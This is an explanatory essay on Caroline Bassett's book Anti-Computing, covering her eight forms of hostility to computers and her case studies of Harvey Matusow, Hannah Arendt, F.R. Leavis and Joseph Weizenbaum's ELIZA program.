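# Caroline Bassett's "Anti-Computing: Dissent and the Machine": Its Argument and Reception

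## What does the book mean by anti-computing, and what does it claim?

*Anti-computing: Dissent and the Machine* is a cultural history of hostility to computers in the seventy or so years after the Second World War. Its author, Caroline Bassett, edited the magazine *MacUser* before she took a doctorate on narrative and new media, according to the University of Cambridge's *What does it mean to be human in a technological world?*. She became Cambridge's first Professor of Digital Humanities in 2019, according to Academia Europaea's biography, *Caroline Bassett*. The book has a 2021 copyright date, but Manchester University Press released it in February 2022, as a 264-page hardback and a free electronic edition. Its cases include the 1960s counter-culture activist Harvey Matusow, the philosopher Hannah Arendt, the critic F.R. Leavis, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and several science-fiction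 novelists.

In *Anti-computing* (2021), Bassett uses the title word in two senses. The first covers any way of doubting, objecting to or refusing computers: a campaign against surveillance, a hostile essay, the British print workers' fight against electronic page make-up in the 1980s, a vague dislike. She even includes a program that refuses to run. The second is a way of doing history, in which she finds occasions when somebody objected to computers and reinterprets the larger story from there. She concedes that a reader might by now feel "a certain irritation" at not having a firmer definition. She says both senses are partial, and she widens and narrows the term as the book goes on.

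Bassett calls what people object to "the computational". She starts from Alan Turing's universal machine, which calculates by following coded instructions, and widens the term to include whatever people at a given time recognise as computers, along with the culture that grows up around them. Her own old car, for example, has a cassette player, wind-up windows and a good deal of digital circuitry, but nobody thinks of it as a computer the way they would a driverless car. A fridge full of sensors still chills the milk, but it also turns the milk into information for a supermarket.

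Bassett mostly excludes hacking from anti-computing. Hackers rework finished technologies, find other uses for them, or use data against its owners, and scholars have studied this at length. Bassett is interested in people who refuse to take part, or who at least question the terms. One reason she gives for the distinction is that businesses are good at taking back what rebels have borrowed from them. She thinks refusal may be disruptive in a different way.

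### The argument

Throughout the book, Bassett argues against the teleological account of computing, which treats the spread of computers as inevitable progress towards a known end. People who hold this view need not claim to predict the future in detail. Machine learning may surprise everyone, and they will still be confident that whatever the technology tends towards will come. They see a technical bottleneck or a new law as a temporary obstruction that engineers and companies will eventually get around.

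Seen this way, dissent looks futile, and Bassett's example is the word "Luddite". The original Luddites, English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century, had rational, if impassioned, arguments against machines that another class was using as political tools. The name now popularly means mindless resistance, and people use it far more often about computers than about looms. Objections regarded as bound to fail also fit poorly into a history of success. In an interview with CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, Bassett said that mainstream computer histories tend to focus on what was made and how.

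So Bassett puts the objections back, as evidence that the path to a computerised society was less direct than it looks in hindsight. The inference is sound, but the objections are evidence only that people contested the path, and whether they could have changed it remains open. Bassett is fairly modest on this point. She compares the exercise to counterfactual history, a way of raising "the possibility of other possibilities", and grants that the campaigns failed if their aim was fewer computers. Dissent has also been rare compared with the general acceptance of computers, and it has never grown into one large movement.

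Finally, Bassett argues that today's hostility to data collection, which many people attribute to big data, has also been shaped by at least thirty years of fears about a "data society". She calls such objections "erratically predictable" because they flare up, fade and can be expected to return in altered form, though nobody can forecast when. This extends an idea from Bassett and Roberts's (2019) article *Automation now and then*, which described anxiety about automation as cyclical and compared the present mainly with the 1950s and 1960s.

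### The division she rejects

To claim that the same objections return, Bassett needs a way of telling which objections are the same. They are usually sorted into two groups. The first contains fears that computers are by nature alien, indifferent and liable to take control. Bassett cites the technologist Bill Joy, who warned that advanced technology might leave no place for human beings. The second contains fears about who controls computers, and its model is George Orwell's *1984*, where the state watches its citizens through a telescreen. The first group implies that objections recur because the machine's nature stays the same, and the second that they recur because society does.

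Bassett thinks this division is powerful but false. Computers are built into the way a society works, so a critic who attacks one is nearly always attacking the other, and she finds hardly any hostility that is purely about the machine or purely about its owners. One example is British hostility to databases in the 1970s, the late 1990s and now. The machines differ greatly across these periods and the politics differ too, but the machines are all digital and the economy is capitalist throughout. Explaining the hostility requires following what changed and what stayed the same in both the technology and the society at once.

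Bassett also objects that the division lets people avoid responsibility. Mark Zuckerberg can blame culture for violence on social media, while governments that have stirred up racial hatred can blame social media. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the division, but it does not prove the division wrong, since a convenient distinction can still be true. The database example is a stronger argument against it.

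### The eight forms

In place of the two boxes Bassett offers eight, each wide enough for complaints about the machine and complaints about power.

1. Control. People fear that computers will escape human control, or that states and markets will use them to lock in their own power. Herbert Marcuse's left-wing critique of technocratic reason belongs here, and so do conservatives who fear that rebellious groups will use computers to defy law and order.
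2. Livelier machines. Computers take over what people do, and in the end take their place, as when a robot does the work of a carer at home.
3. The hollowing-out of everyday life. Social contact by way of screens and platforms grows thin, and attention breaks up; digital detox camps are a direct response.
4. The threat to human culture. Code and databases crowd out older forms or press different cultures into one standard, as in the complaint that games are displacing stories.
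5. Accident and catastrophe. Some processes become so complex that neither people nor machines control the outcome, for example when automated trading sets off a market crash.
6. "Horrible humans". The fault lies with people, who do things through a computer that they would not do where others could see them and hold them to account. Online shaming is an instance.
7. Standardisation and quantification. Computers chop the world into countable pieces, so that judgement and exceptions lose out; critics of management by numbers make this complaint.
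8. Too much information. People produce and circulate more than anyone can interpret. Worry about big data is a recent version of what she considers one of the longest-standing complaints.

Bassett discusses AI under several headings rather than giving it its own. In the opening chapter it appears most prominently under livelier machines, where the fears range from unemployment to human extinction. It also appears under accident, because neural networks may do things their makers never intended, and under culture, because a biased system can impose one group's norms on everybody. Bassett mentions bias under both culture and accident in that chapter, but in the last chapter she moves it to standardisation, where her best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that learned to produce Nazi statements.

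Bassett's later criticism of large language models could fit under culture or standardisation. In a 2025 interview, Academia Europaea's *Gender, technology, and resistance*, she said that these models learn from us and tend to narrow discourse and reproduce the canonical, which makes dominant ideas more powerful and oppositional ones less so. She thinks this outcome is likely under present funding, but not inevitable.

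### The classification in 2020

In the closing chapter, Bassett applies the eight forms to the hostility toward computers in her own time. She began in 2020 with three or four books on Amazon and followed the site's recommendations until she had sixty-four titles critical of computers, most of them published in the previous five years. She worked mostly from titles, blurbs and readers' comments. This is a loose version of what the literary scholar Franco Moretti calls distant reading, which means studying many books at once without reading each one closely. Bassett admits that her approach was barely a method.

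Every form of anti-computing had its books, though the complaints had shifted. Those about control now blamed technology companies, as in Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and often expressed disappointment that the internet had not set people free as it should have. The category of livelier machines included James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, on the dangers of advanced AI, and Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, on jobs. Bassett also put Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence* there, although it makes nearly the opposite complaint, that AI fails to deliver what its promoters promise. The category covering the hollowing-out of everyday life had "exploded", with books on screen addiction, solitude, and how to log off.

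Critics also applied old arguments to new targets. Those who once set gaming against reading now worried about screen time in general, and deepfakes had revived arguments that news photographers used to have about Photoshop. Under "accident", writers increasingly tied computing to environmental damage and unchecked growth, and automatic weapons, once a subject of the *Terminator* films, now came up in discussions of real weapon systems. Under "too much information", Bassett found less worry about the amount of information than about the remedies for it, such as the filtered news that Eli Pariser attacked in *The Filter Bubble*.

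Bassett pays special attention to "horrible humans", and her explanation of its growth is partly political. After Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote, and as extremism spread on the platforms, nastiness between individuals began to look like a danger to public life. She calls the result a moral panic about the relationship between the personal and the political, to which trolling, fake news and the far right could all contribute.

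Another part is who gets blamed. If the problem is bad behaviour, the remedy is for people to behave better, or at least to protect themselves, so many of the books were self-help. One, Sherri Mabry Gordon's *Coping with Online Flaming and Trolling*, is addressed to teenagers. Bassett connects this with a wider tendency, in an economy organised through computers, to push responsibility onto individuals. The platforms can tolerate this kind of criticism, and she thinks they somewhat encourage it.

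The political explanation is plausible, but Bassett's evidence for the growth is thin. She doesn't count the titles under each heading or compare her results with a similar search from an earlier decade. Amazon also has a commercial reason to list self-help books, as she notes. At first the heading covered complaints about people as opposed to governments or corporations, but by the last chapter it also includes anger at the companies that run the platforms, so some of the growth comes from widening the category.

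### What the category can exclude

The term "anti-computing" is loose in the same way. Bassett's examples include train passengers who prefer silence to electronic noise ("bathetically perhaps", she adds). Someone who dislikes a stranger's phone speaker might have disliked a transistor radio just as much. It is hard to see what the computer adds to the objection, or whom the term excludes if it covers these passengers.

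Bassett has a few tests for what counts as anti-computing. The hostility must be directed at computing in some way, even if it is part of a larger attack on technology or modern life. It should be dissent rather than clever reuse. She also treats individual feelings mainly as signs of a collective unease, so one person's feeling might count if enough others share it. None of these tests is firm. Later in the opening chapter, she says that a broad map of anti-computing could include some kinds of hacking after all, along with glitches and even materials, such as vinyl and paper, that "resist" computers. She also names fatalism as one of the ways people accept computers, yet puts "acknowledged fatalism" first in her list of the emotions of anti-computing.

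Bassett defends the classification as a working tool. She calls it provisional and incomplete, and says it does not come from a "robust, data-driven investigation". People she showed it to suggested another category or two, but nobody produced a more complete map. She expects and wants the forms to overlap, because she is looking for connections that a stricter scheme would cut. She also thinks the eight forms clearly improve on the old two-way division, and on this she seems right. They help a reader notice that people who complain about trolls assign blame quite differently from people who complain about market crashes, which the old division obscures.

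The scheme gives weaker support to the claim that dissent recurs. Its categories are so wide that almost any complaint from any decade fits one of them, and two complaints in the same category may share little beyond the label. A worker who feared for his job in 1964 and a reader of *Our Final Invention* both belong in the category of livelier machines. To show that one fear descends from the other, or even closely resembles it, a historian has to examine the particular cases, which Bassett does for most of the book.

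### Where Bassett stands

Bassett writes that she is "not declaring for anti-computing". She says the book is not a manifesto, or a call for a slowdown or a return to primitive life. She has written sympathetically about refusal elsewhere, but she has also argued that other kinds of computing are possible and that people can use them as "tools for justice".

Bassett takes a side in the last chapter, where she argues for "systematic critique", by which she means criticism of the economic order that computers now help to run. She thinks disgust at other people's behaviour doesn't go far enough, and neither does self-help, since a week offline may make a reader feel better but changes nothing else. She describes her own position as "at times anti-anti-computing".

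Bassett planned a chapter on total refusal but found almost nobody to include. Survivalists go online, though carefully. Religious movements opposed to Western modernity use the internet, and even primitivists are not entirely against computers. She found computers completely removed only in visions of the end of the world, where people usually disappear too. Refusal is also difficult in practice. As she told the University of Cambridge, she could switch off her device, but the room would still be networked, and she could refuse Apple Pay, but a credit card would hardly be different. In 2025 she told Academia Europaea that she and her co-authors on an earlier book, *Furious*, were "not anti-computing in a global sense". They objected to waste, misdirection and the failure to account for how computing harms particular groups, regions and the environment.

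## How did Harvey Matusow and Hannah Arendt oppose computers in the 1960s?

Harvey Matusow, an American ex-informer living in London, thought governments and companies would use computers to keep files on people, and that nobody would be able to correct those files. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, worried instead about how people would live once computers had taken their jobs. Bassett gives each a chapter, though neither fits her category of anti-computing perfectly.

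### From informer to campaigner

Matusow grew up in the Bronx, served in the US army in Europe, and joined the American Communist Party in 1947 because, he later said, he wanted to be somebody. In February 1950 he offered to inform for the FBI. On May Day he took 144 photographs of friends at a New York parade. He found it easier after the first one, and wrote that "the camera was functioning as an informer, not I."

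The Communist Party expelled Matusow in 1951, and he became a professional informer. He testified before the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated supposed Communists, and campaigned for Senator Joseph McCarthy. He also worked with *Counterattack*, an anti-communist journal whose owners sold information about suspects to employers such as General Electric. According to Matusow, the journal kept thousands of cross-indexed names. He took some of the names he gave from newspapers and invented others. He claimed that more than 100 Communists worked on the Sunday edition of the *New York Times*, though its staff was much smaller than that.

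In *False Witness* (1955), Matusow admitted that he had lied under oath. Its publishers, Albert Kahn and Angus Cameron, hoped to reopen the cases of people he had helped convict, such as Clinton Jencks, a miners' union leader. Matusow went to prison for perjury in 1956 for his statements about the government lawyer Roy Cohn, not for the lies he had confessed to. Time's *Guerrilla War Against Computers* later reported that he had testified falsely against some 250 people and spent five years in prison. The five years probably include his parole, since Bassett writes that he left prison early and finished his supervision in September 1961.

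Matusow moved to England, where he broadcast on the BBC, made films, collected taxis and wrote for the underground magazines *Oz* and *International Times*.

### The society against data processing

Bassett says Matusow founded the International Society for the Abolition of Data Processing Machines in 1968 or a little earlier, though ibiblio's *The Beast of Business* gives the date as 1969. Members received a card with a red slingshot on it, a reference to David and Goliath. Despite the society's name, Matusow accepted computers in mathematics and science, but he objected to their use in business and government, where he thought they tyrannised the individual.

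Matusow complained that firms treated the computer as a god that made no mistakes, and he disliked the prospect of computers programming other computers. He also expected that people would have to change themselves to suit the programs. But he complained most often about errors. He thought that if somebody entered a false statement about a person, everyone else would believe the machine, and the person would have no way to clear their name.

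Matusow's book *The Beast of Business* (1968) was both a collection of "computer atrocities" and a sabotage manual. According to its cover, readers would learn how to demagnetise their cheques and have tons of broken biscuits delivered to people they disliked. He told Time that the best way to deal with a punched card, the stiff card that carried data into a computer, was to cut a few extra holes in it with a razor blade. He said he had done this to a magazine subscription card and received 23 copies a week, with a note thanking him for using the magazine in his current-events class. He also recommended paying utility bills promptly, but a penny or two over or under the amount due.

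Bassett points out that most of this remained talk. Matusow told members they needn't march on IBM, because theirs was "a cool organization". In 1970 he published a spoof official form in *Oz*, headed "On Human Individual Dignity", with boxes for readers to fill in about their "information quota allowances" and their gains and losses of information.

The number of people who joined Matusow's society is uncertain. The *Daily Mirror* reported in April 1969 that Britain had more than 5,000 computers, and Matusow predicted that his supporters would soon outnumber them. Press reports put the membership at 5,000 and later at 6,000 or 7,000, but *Time* gave only 1,500. Bassett says without qualification that the society had up to 7,000 members, but elsewhere in the chapter she warns that political organisations often inflate such numbers, and that Matusow knew this well. The much lower figure in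 *Time* is a good reason to trust her warning.

Matusow received many letters after he appeared on John Peel's radio programme in 1969, and they are better evidence that others shared his concerns. The journalist Rex Malik discussed the letters in *New Scientist* and found widespread irritation and distrust, including a fear of handing over too much to machines. One correspondent wanted to help wreck computers. Malik wasn't impartial, since Bassett's notes mention work that he and Matusow drafted together. Some reviewers thought the public was mainly annoyed by direct mail. Still, politicians discussing a 1969 privacy bill took Matusow's views seriously, and he attended a civil liberties forum on the "Databank Society".

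### Blacklists as databases

Bassett uses the list to connect the two halves of Matusow's life. She argues that the blacklists of the 1950s were already databases, although they were on paper. Their compilers took names from press reports, and the press then cited the lists as proof. The FBI soon realised that Matusow was unreliable, but the Justice Department kept using him as a witness because he was known as an FBI informer. People on a list had almost no way of getting their names removed. Matusow feared that computers would put everybody in this position.

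Bassett uses Matusow's case to add to a familiar history of the counter-culture. Fred Turner and other historians have described how some American radicals came to embrace computers, which they had once seen as military machines, and helped create the culture of Silicon Valley. Matusow also belonged to the counter-culture, but he opposed computers. Bassett suggests he did so because he knew from experience what a database could do to people, even though he knew little about the circuitry.

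The comparison between blacklists and databases is a good one, and it would hold even if Matusow had lied about everything, because a false entry does damage whether it is on an index card or magnetic tape. Bassett's account of why he turned against computers is less reliable, since much of it comes from an archive at the University of Sussex that Matusow assembled himself, and he kept revising his story. In a 1998 interview he said he had been toying with Congress all along. Other records support the main facts of his informing, and Bassett also draws on Robert Lichtman and Ronald Cohen's history *Deadly Farce* (2004), though they used the same archive.

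Bassett says that Matusow's motives are impossible to know, but she also says his papers make it clear that his hostility to computers came from having seen lists used as weapons. If so, it is odd that his journalism in England rarely mentioned his own part in McCarthyism. He may also have had a commercial motive. People from the publisher of *The Beast of Business* sat on the society's board, so the society helped to sell the book, and Matusow even asked IBM to back it. Bassett concedes that he had arguably found a new "gimmick", but he may also have been sincere.

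In her chapter, Bassett doesn't assign Matusow to any of her eight forms of anti-computing. He seems to belong mainly under "control", because he feared what states and companies would do with their files. His complaint that people would have to fit the program also belongs under "standardisation".

Matusow's campaign had faded by the mid-1970s. Office workers had grown used to computers, and home computers and games later made the idea of one giant databank less vivid. Matusow returned to the United States and lived for a time in communities with very little technology. He later softened towards computers and appeared on the early web as Job Matusow.

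### The cybernation scare

Americans had been arguing about jobs rather than the files that worried Matusow. In 1962 the political scientist Donald Michael coined "cybernation" for automation combined with computers, and predicted that it would cause mass unemployment. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution took up the idea in a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The committee's members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. They described three revolutions happening together, in cybernation, nuclear weapons and human rights.

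The committee argued that because most people get their income from a job, a worker replaced by a machine can no longer buy much. Fewer goods are then made and other workers lose their jobs, even though the country could produce enough for everyone. The committee reported that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, that official unemployment was about 5.5 per cent, and that the rate for Black teenagers was about 30 per cent. It also estimated that more than eight million people wanted work, twice the official count of the unemployed.

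The committee wanted to separate income from employment, not to slow the machines down. It demanded "an adequate income as a matter of right", a phrase quoted in Modern Age's hostile reply, *To get the whole world out of bed*. The White House answered politely that Johnson was already fighting poverty. From the left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the committee's analysis but argued that capitalism could not solve the problem.

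In June 1964 Alice Mary Hilton, a programmer who had signed the memorandum, gathered people from many sides of this argument at a New York hotel for the First Annual Conference on the Cybercultural Revolution. Hilton wanted to complete cybernation as quickly as possible, partly because she thought a slow transition would be more dangerous. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, expected men to keep working for at least two more decades. Others looked forward to art and science flourishing, and a trade unionist imagined the computer as "a giant cerebellum" that would take care of the details.

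Victor Perlo, a left-wing economist close to the Communist Party, blamed mass unemployment on capitalism, not machines. He wanted a planned economy, and expected new jobs under the sea, in space and in medicine. W.H. Ferry, another signatory of the memorandum, told him his thinking belonged to the nineteenth century.

James Boggs, a Black car worker and activist, had less affection for work. In *The Negro and Cybernation*, Boggs (1966) wrote that Black Americans had always been "the last hired and the first fired", and had taken the jobs, houses and schools that white people left behind. He argued that cybernation was now removing the jobs at the bottom, and that technical training would not solve this because computers would eventually take over much of the technical work too.

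Bassett reports Boggs's view that Black Americans were well placed for the new society because they already had experience of being shut out of work. In his paper, Boggs gives a more political reason. Black Americans who found jobs were going into teaching, social work and the civil service, where he expected people to decide how society would use its machines. Those without jobs would have to fight politically for a share of what the machines produced, and employers would have less control over them than over employees.

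Betty Friedan, author of *The Feminine Mystique*, pointed out that most people discussing the cybercultural revolution were men. Housewives with modern appliances already knew about involuntary leisure, she said, so half the population was living in the cybercultural era. "Will you let women in?" she asked. When Bassett interviewed Hilton in 2010, Hilton could not remember Friedan being there, but the published proceedings record Friedan's remarks.

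### Arendt on vacant time

Arendt came to the conference six years after publishing *The Human Condition*, which divides the active life into labour, work and action. People labour to stay alive. They grow food, cook it, eat it and have to begin again. Work produces things that last, such as a table or a building. Action is what people do and say together in public, above all in politics, and it can start something new.

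Arendt thought modern society had turned most work into labour. A craftsman could look at the table he had made, but a factory worker only took part in a process, collected a wage and spent it. People had also come to see themselves mainly as jobholders. Automation therefore threatened to take away the one activity they still had and create what she called "a society of laborers without labor" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Attention and the Moral Life*).

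In the book, the end of labour no longer seemed utopian to Arendt. She goes further in her conference paper, where, as Bassett describes it, she treats full cybernation as a fact and hardly discusses the transition. She begins with machines that can play chess. If a machine can do something that used to mark human intelligence, she says, people need a different measure of what makes them human. She also distinguishes computer storage from remembrance, which depends on people doing things in the world that others think worth remembering.

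Arendt also argued that people adapt because the world around them conditions them, often without their noticing. She herself had gone from horse-drawn carriages to credit cards in one lifetime. But such conditioning requires a world that people are engaged with, and she thought a jobless majority would have only empty hours. "Vacant time is not a conditioner," she told the conference. "Vacant time is nothingness." People might be unable to adapt to empty time, even if they had adapted to everything else.

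Arendt distinguished vacant time from leisure. Ancient Greek citizens did not have to labour, but politics left them no idle time. The Romans gave their idle population bread and circuses. She expected the cybernated society to look more like Rome, and told those hoping for a cultural renaissance that free time alone does not produce culture. She said even privileged groups had traditionally found complete freedom hard to handle.

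### The audience's objections

This last point annoyed people. Hilton, who admired Arendt enormously, remarked that leisure always seemed to be something other people couldn't handle. The objection is strong, because Arendt's evidence is that the rich found leisure difficult, which hardly shows that everyone else would find it impossible.

Arendt also said she would speak from the average American citizen's point of view, not for any particular class. That left her with little to say about Black workers who would lose their jobs first, or about women whose work at home had never counted as a job. Bassett compares this with Arendt's essay on school desegregation in Little Rock, in which Arendt criticised Black parents for choosing schools as the place to fight segregation. In both cases Arendt kept politics apart from what she called the social, and many people thought this put her on the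 wrong side.

Boggs's paper challenges Arendt's conclusion more directly, although it doesn't mention her. He expected people without jobs to become more political. The civil rights movement made this plausible, and that summer the Freedom Schools in Mississippi, which taught Black citizens about their rights, put the Triple Revolution on their curriculum. Both Boggs and Arendt could be right, because he was describing people who had been denied a share of the wealth and had good reason to fight for it, while she was thinking of a later society in which everyone already had enough.

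Arendt's own philosophy makes the bleak conclusion harder to accept. She believed that everyone is capable of action simply because they were born. In her introduction to a later edition of Arendt's book, Margaret Canovan says that Arendt wanted to remind readers of this capacity even in unlikely circumstances, and that she admired the citizens' councils of the 1956 Hungarian Revolution. People with an adequate income and a free week would seem to have a better chance of acting than the Hungarians did. Arendt would probably answer that free time isn't enough, because people also need a public world to act in, and a society of consumers has let that world disappear. If so, it began to disappear well before the computer.

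### Was Arendt against computers?

Bassett concludes that "Arendt was anti-computing". Her best evidence is that Arendt's general criticism of modern society in the book became a specific and much darker warning in the paper, when she was discussing computers with people who expected them to end work. Bassett's definition of anti-computing also includes hostility to computing that is part of a larger attack on modern life, so Arendt fits it.

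The label is still misleading, because Arendt opposed the future that enthusiasts expected from computers. She attacked the hope that people freed from work would automatically live well, but she didn't ask anyone to build fewer computers or refuse to use them. Most of her objection would have gone if those people had filled their time with politics, even with the computers still running. By 1970, in *On Violence*, she had put unemployment aside and was warning that the spread of machines and techniques threatened whole nations.

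Bassett doesn't assign Arendt to one of the eight forms in this chapter either. The conference as a whole fits livelier machines, the category for computers that replace people. Arendt's argument seems closer to the hollowing-out of everyday life, though Bassett's examples of that form mostly concern screens and online contact.

The cybernation scare ended quickly. Bassett says the idea lost support and Daniel Bell's account of a "post-industrial" society built on knowledge won out over it. Bell also sat on the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, and the introduction to its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), suggests a simpler reason. After the tax cuts that began in 1964, unemployment fell from 5.4 to about 4 per cent, and as the war in Vietnam grew, people started to worry about inflation instead. The commission thought the underlying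 problems were still urgent and recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

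## How did a literary critic, a computer scientist and novelists object to computing?

The critic F.R. Leavis objected to a society that valued only what it could measure. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was alarmed when people confided in a simple program he had written. The novelists Marge Piercy and Hannu Rajaniemi imagined minds owned by whoever had built or copied them. Only Weizenbaum was writing mainly about computers, so the others are harder for Bassett to fit into her history.

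### Leavis against Snow

In May 1959 C.P. Snow, a novelist and civil servant who had trained as a scientist, gave a lecture in Cambridge on "the two cultures". He said that scientists and literary intellectuals no longer understood each other, and that a cultured person was expected to have read Shakespeare but not to be able to explain the second law of thermodynamics. Brown (2026) explains in *Revisiting the Two Cultures Debate Sixty Years On* that Snow thought this was holding Britain back, because people with no understanding of science ran the country. Snow said scientists had "the future in their bones" and called literary intellectuals natural Luddites.

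Leavis replied in February 1962 at Downing College, Cambridge, where he taught English. The novelist Howard Jacobson, then one of his students, told Brown that Leavis spoke quietly while university dignitaries gathered their robes and walked out one by one. Leavis called Snow "intellectually as undistinguished as it is possible to be". He also pretended to remember hearing that "an electronic brain called Charlie" composed Snow's novels from chapter headings. Snow's first name was Charles, and Bassett paraphrases the joke in her interview with CRASSH as "a computer named Charles". The philosopher Toulmin (1962) answered that illogic as gross as Leavis's amounted to "an abuse of language".

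Snow measured progress by things like productivity, hygiene and the standard of living. Leavis's insults came with an argument that people also needed a sense that their lives meant something, and that Snow had nothing to say about this. He called the outlook he was attacking "technologico-Benthamism", after Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who judged laws and actions by the total happiness they produced. Leavis meant a society that uses technology to organise life around what it can count, and discards "significances, values and non-measurable ends".

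Leavis had been making a version of this argument since 1932, when he helped found the journal *Scrutiny*. Its writers believed that industry had destroyed an "organic community" in which people shared their work, customs and language. Leavis accepted that this community had gone for good, but he thought something of it survived in English literature, so he wanted English at the centre of university education.

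### Was Leavis talking about computers?

Bassett builds her reading on Leavis's joke that a computer called Charlie wrote Snow's novels. She thinks the joke contains Leavis's whole argument, though most people would take it as a remark about wooden prose. If a machine can write novels, calculation has replaced human judgement in literature, the last place where Leavis thought the old community survived. She suggests that he attacked Snow so personally because he saw him as a kind of calculating machine.

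There is some support for this. Business computing was just beginning in Britain, and at least one contemporary linked the dispute to automation. Bassett quotes a *Spectator* editorial on the dispute that expressed concern about people being carried into the future "like children in the arms of automation". Later, The Spectator (1993) described the lecture as a homily against "the dehumanising nature of a technocratic society", and Brown reads the joke as an early warning about the emptiness of AI.

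But this is a single joke about Snow's novels, and the idea behind it wasn't new. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had made writing a test of whether a machine could be conscious, as Crosthwaite (2011) recounts in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*. Bassett's best quotation from Leavis about calculation is his complaint about planners who expect quality to take care of itself. She says he wrote it "long before" the lecture, but she takes it from *Nor Shall My Sword*, which came out ten years after the lecture.

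Leavis also insisted that he was not a Luddite. When he published the lecture as a pamphlet, he printed an essay by a scientist, Michael Yudkin, alongside it, and he stressed that he had nothing against science. He wanted people to put as much effort into deciding what technology was for as into developing it. His text strongly supports a reading about technology and measurement. It uses computers as an illustration, and he barely meets Bassett's own requirement that the hostility be directed at computing in some way.

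The chapter's title, "Polemical acts of rare extremism: Two Cultures and a hat", refers to *At the Drop of Another Hat*, a 1963 revue by the comic duo Flanders and Swann. In one number they explain that you must address a scientist in his own language, for example by sending "the reciprocal of Pi to your good wife". Then they sing the first and second laws of thermodynamics. Even a silly song like this could supply the scientific literacy Snow wanted. Other songs mourn closed railway stations and complain about people dumping bedsteads in the countryside.

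Bassett uses the revue to show that unease about progress was common in England, well beyond the readers of *Scrutiny*. This is reasonable, and she admits that a stage act is not a systematic political critique. But the revue doesn't connect that unease to computing, because none of the songs she discusses is about a computer, and the saddest is about trains.

Bassett dislikes Leavis's nationalism and his habit of treating a white, English idea of humanity as universal, and she points out that both sides of the dispute were men talking to men. She also sees a similarity to his thinking in the Brexit campaign, which combined distrust of experts with an appeal to the nation.

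In her closing chapter, Bassett mentions Leavis in passing as an early source for one of her eight forms of anti-computing, the hollowing-out of everyday life. He thought literature was the last refuge of a way of life, so he seems to fit at least as well under another form, the threat to human culture. His complaint about measurement would also fit under standardisation. These last two classifications are inferences, not Bassett's own.

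### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum named his program ELIZA, after the heroine of Shaw's *Pygmalion*. It held typed conversations in English. Bassett dates it to the early 1970s, but her bibliography lists Weizenbaum's 1966 paper about it, and Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, also places it in the 1960s.

ELIZA consisted of a program that looked for keywords and rearranged the user's sentences, and a separate script that specified which keywords to look for and what to do with them. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of Carl Rogers's school, who draws patients out by reflecting their words back to them.

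Weizenbaum's *talking cure*, a transcript of one conversation, shows how ELIZA produced its replies. When the client typed "You don't argue with me", ELIZA replied "Why do you think I don't argue with you". The program only had to recognise the pattern "you ... me", swap the pronouns and put a stock phrase in front. When the client said that their father was afraid of everybody, the word "father" triggered a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. The client answered "Bullies". The script had no keyword for that, so ELIZA went back to something the client had said earlier and asked whether the answer had to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". Nothing in the program represented what a bully or a boyfriend is, even though the reply looks like a shrewd connection between them.

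The therapist's role made these tricks much easier to get away with, because a therapist can answer almost any statement with a question, and an odd question may even seem deep. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, Weizenbaum had long been interested in psychology and realised that a therapist's way of speaking might be easy to automate. He always said he had chosen the role for convenience.

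### Why Weizenbaum turned against his field

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA. Some psychiatrists thought the program could become a nearly complete form of automatic psychotherapy. One of them, Weizenbaum's friend Kenneth Colby, had worked in a large state hospital where, according to 99% Invisible, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. Other people claimed Weizenbaum had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language, though ELIZA was easy to trick into talking nonsense.

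All this horrified him. He wrote that a short time with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a sentence nazzal quotes in *Her Name Was ELIZA*. Researchers now call the tendency to credit a program with human-like knowledge the "Eliza effect". Holohan and Müller write in *Beyond humanism* that chatbots sold as companions or therapists use this effect and have millions of registered users.

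The best argument against Weizenbaum's horror at computerized therapy is that patients like Colby's may have no other help available if they see a therapist only twelve times a year. Weizenbaum could reply that this was a reason to hire more therapists, and that a cheap imitation would make it easier to avoid hiring them.

Weizenbaum set out his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). Many AI researchers assumed that reasoning was a form of logic, so that a programmer could in principle turn any human thinking into a program. Weizenbaum thought this confused calculation, which applies rules to reach a result, with judgement, which requires somebody to decide what matters. He thought people could judge only because they had bodies, had grown up among others who treated them as human, and had hopes and fears of their own. He found it "hard to see what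 it could mean to say a computer hopes".

Weizenbaum feared that people who forgot the difference would start to treat political and moral conflicts as technical faults. If two groups want incompatible things, an expert with a computer may call their conflict a failure of communication and try to fix it with better information. The values they disagree about are then no longer discussed. He thought people had begun to reason this way long before electronic computers, but that computers made such reasoning seem far more plausible.

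Weizenbaum's 1976 book argues that no computer could ever fully reproduce human thought. It argues separately that people should not give computers certain jobs, however capable they become. Weizenbaum said that questions about the computer's place would be urgent even if it could imitate people in every respect. He therefore wanted to limit where people used computers rather than what engineers could make them do. Conversational programs have improved enormously since 1976, but the second claim never depended on their being bad at conversation.

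### ELIZA as a therapist

Bassett accepts much of this but thinks Weizenbaum underrated ELIZA's role as a therapist, which she believes mattered as much as its code. She compares Rogers with the psychologist B.F. Skinner, who wanted to improve people's behaviour by changing their surroundings and saw no need for the idea of an inner self. Skinner called the result "automatic goodness". Weizenbaum drew ELIZA's script from Rogers, and people used the program to tell stories about themselves, although a machine might seem better suited to Skinner's approach. Partly as a thought experiment, Bassett asks whether ELIZA was a computer with anti-computing impulses.

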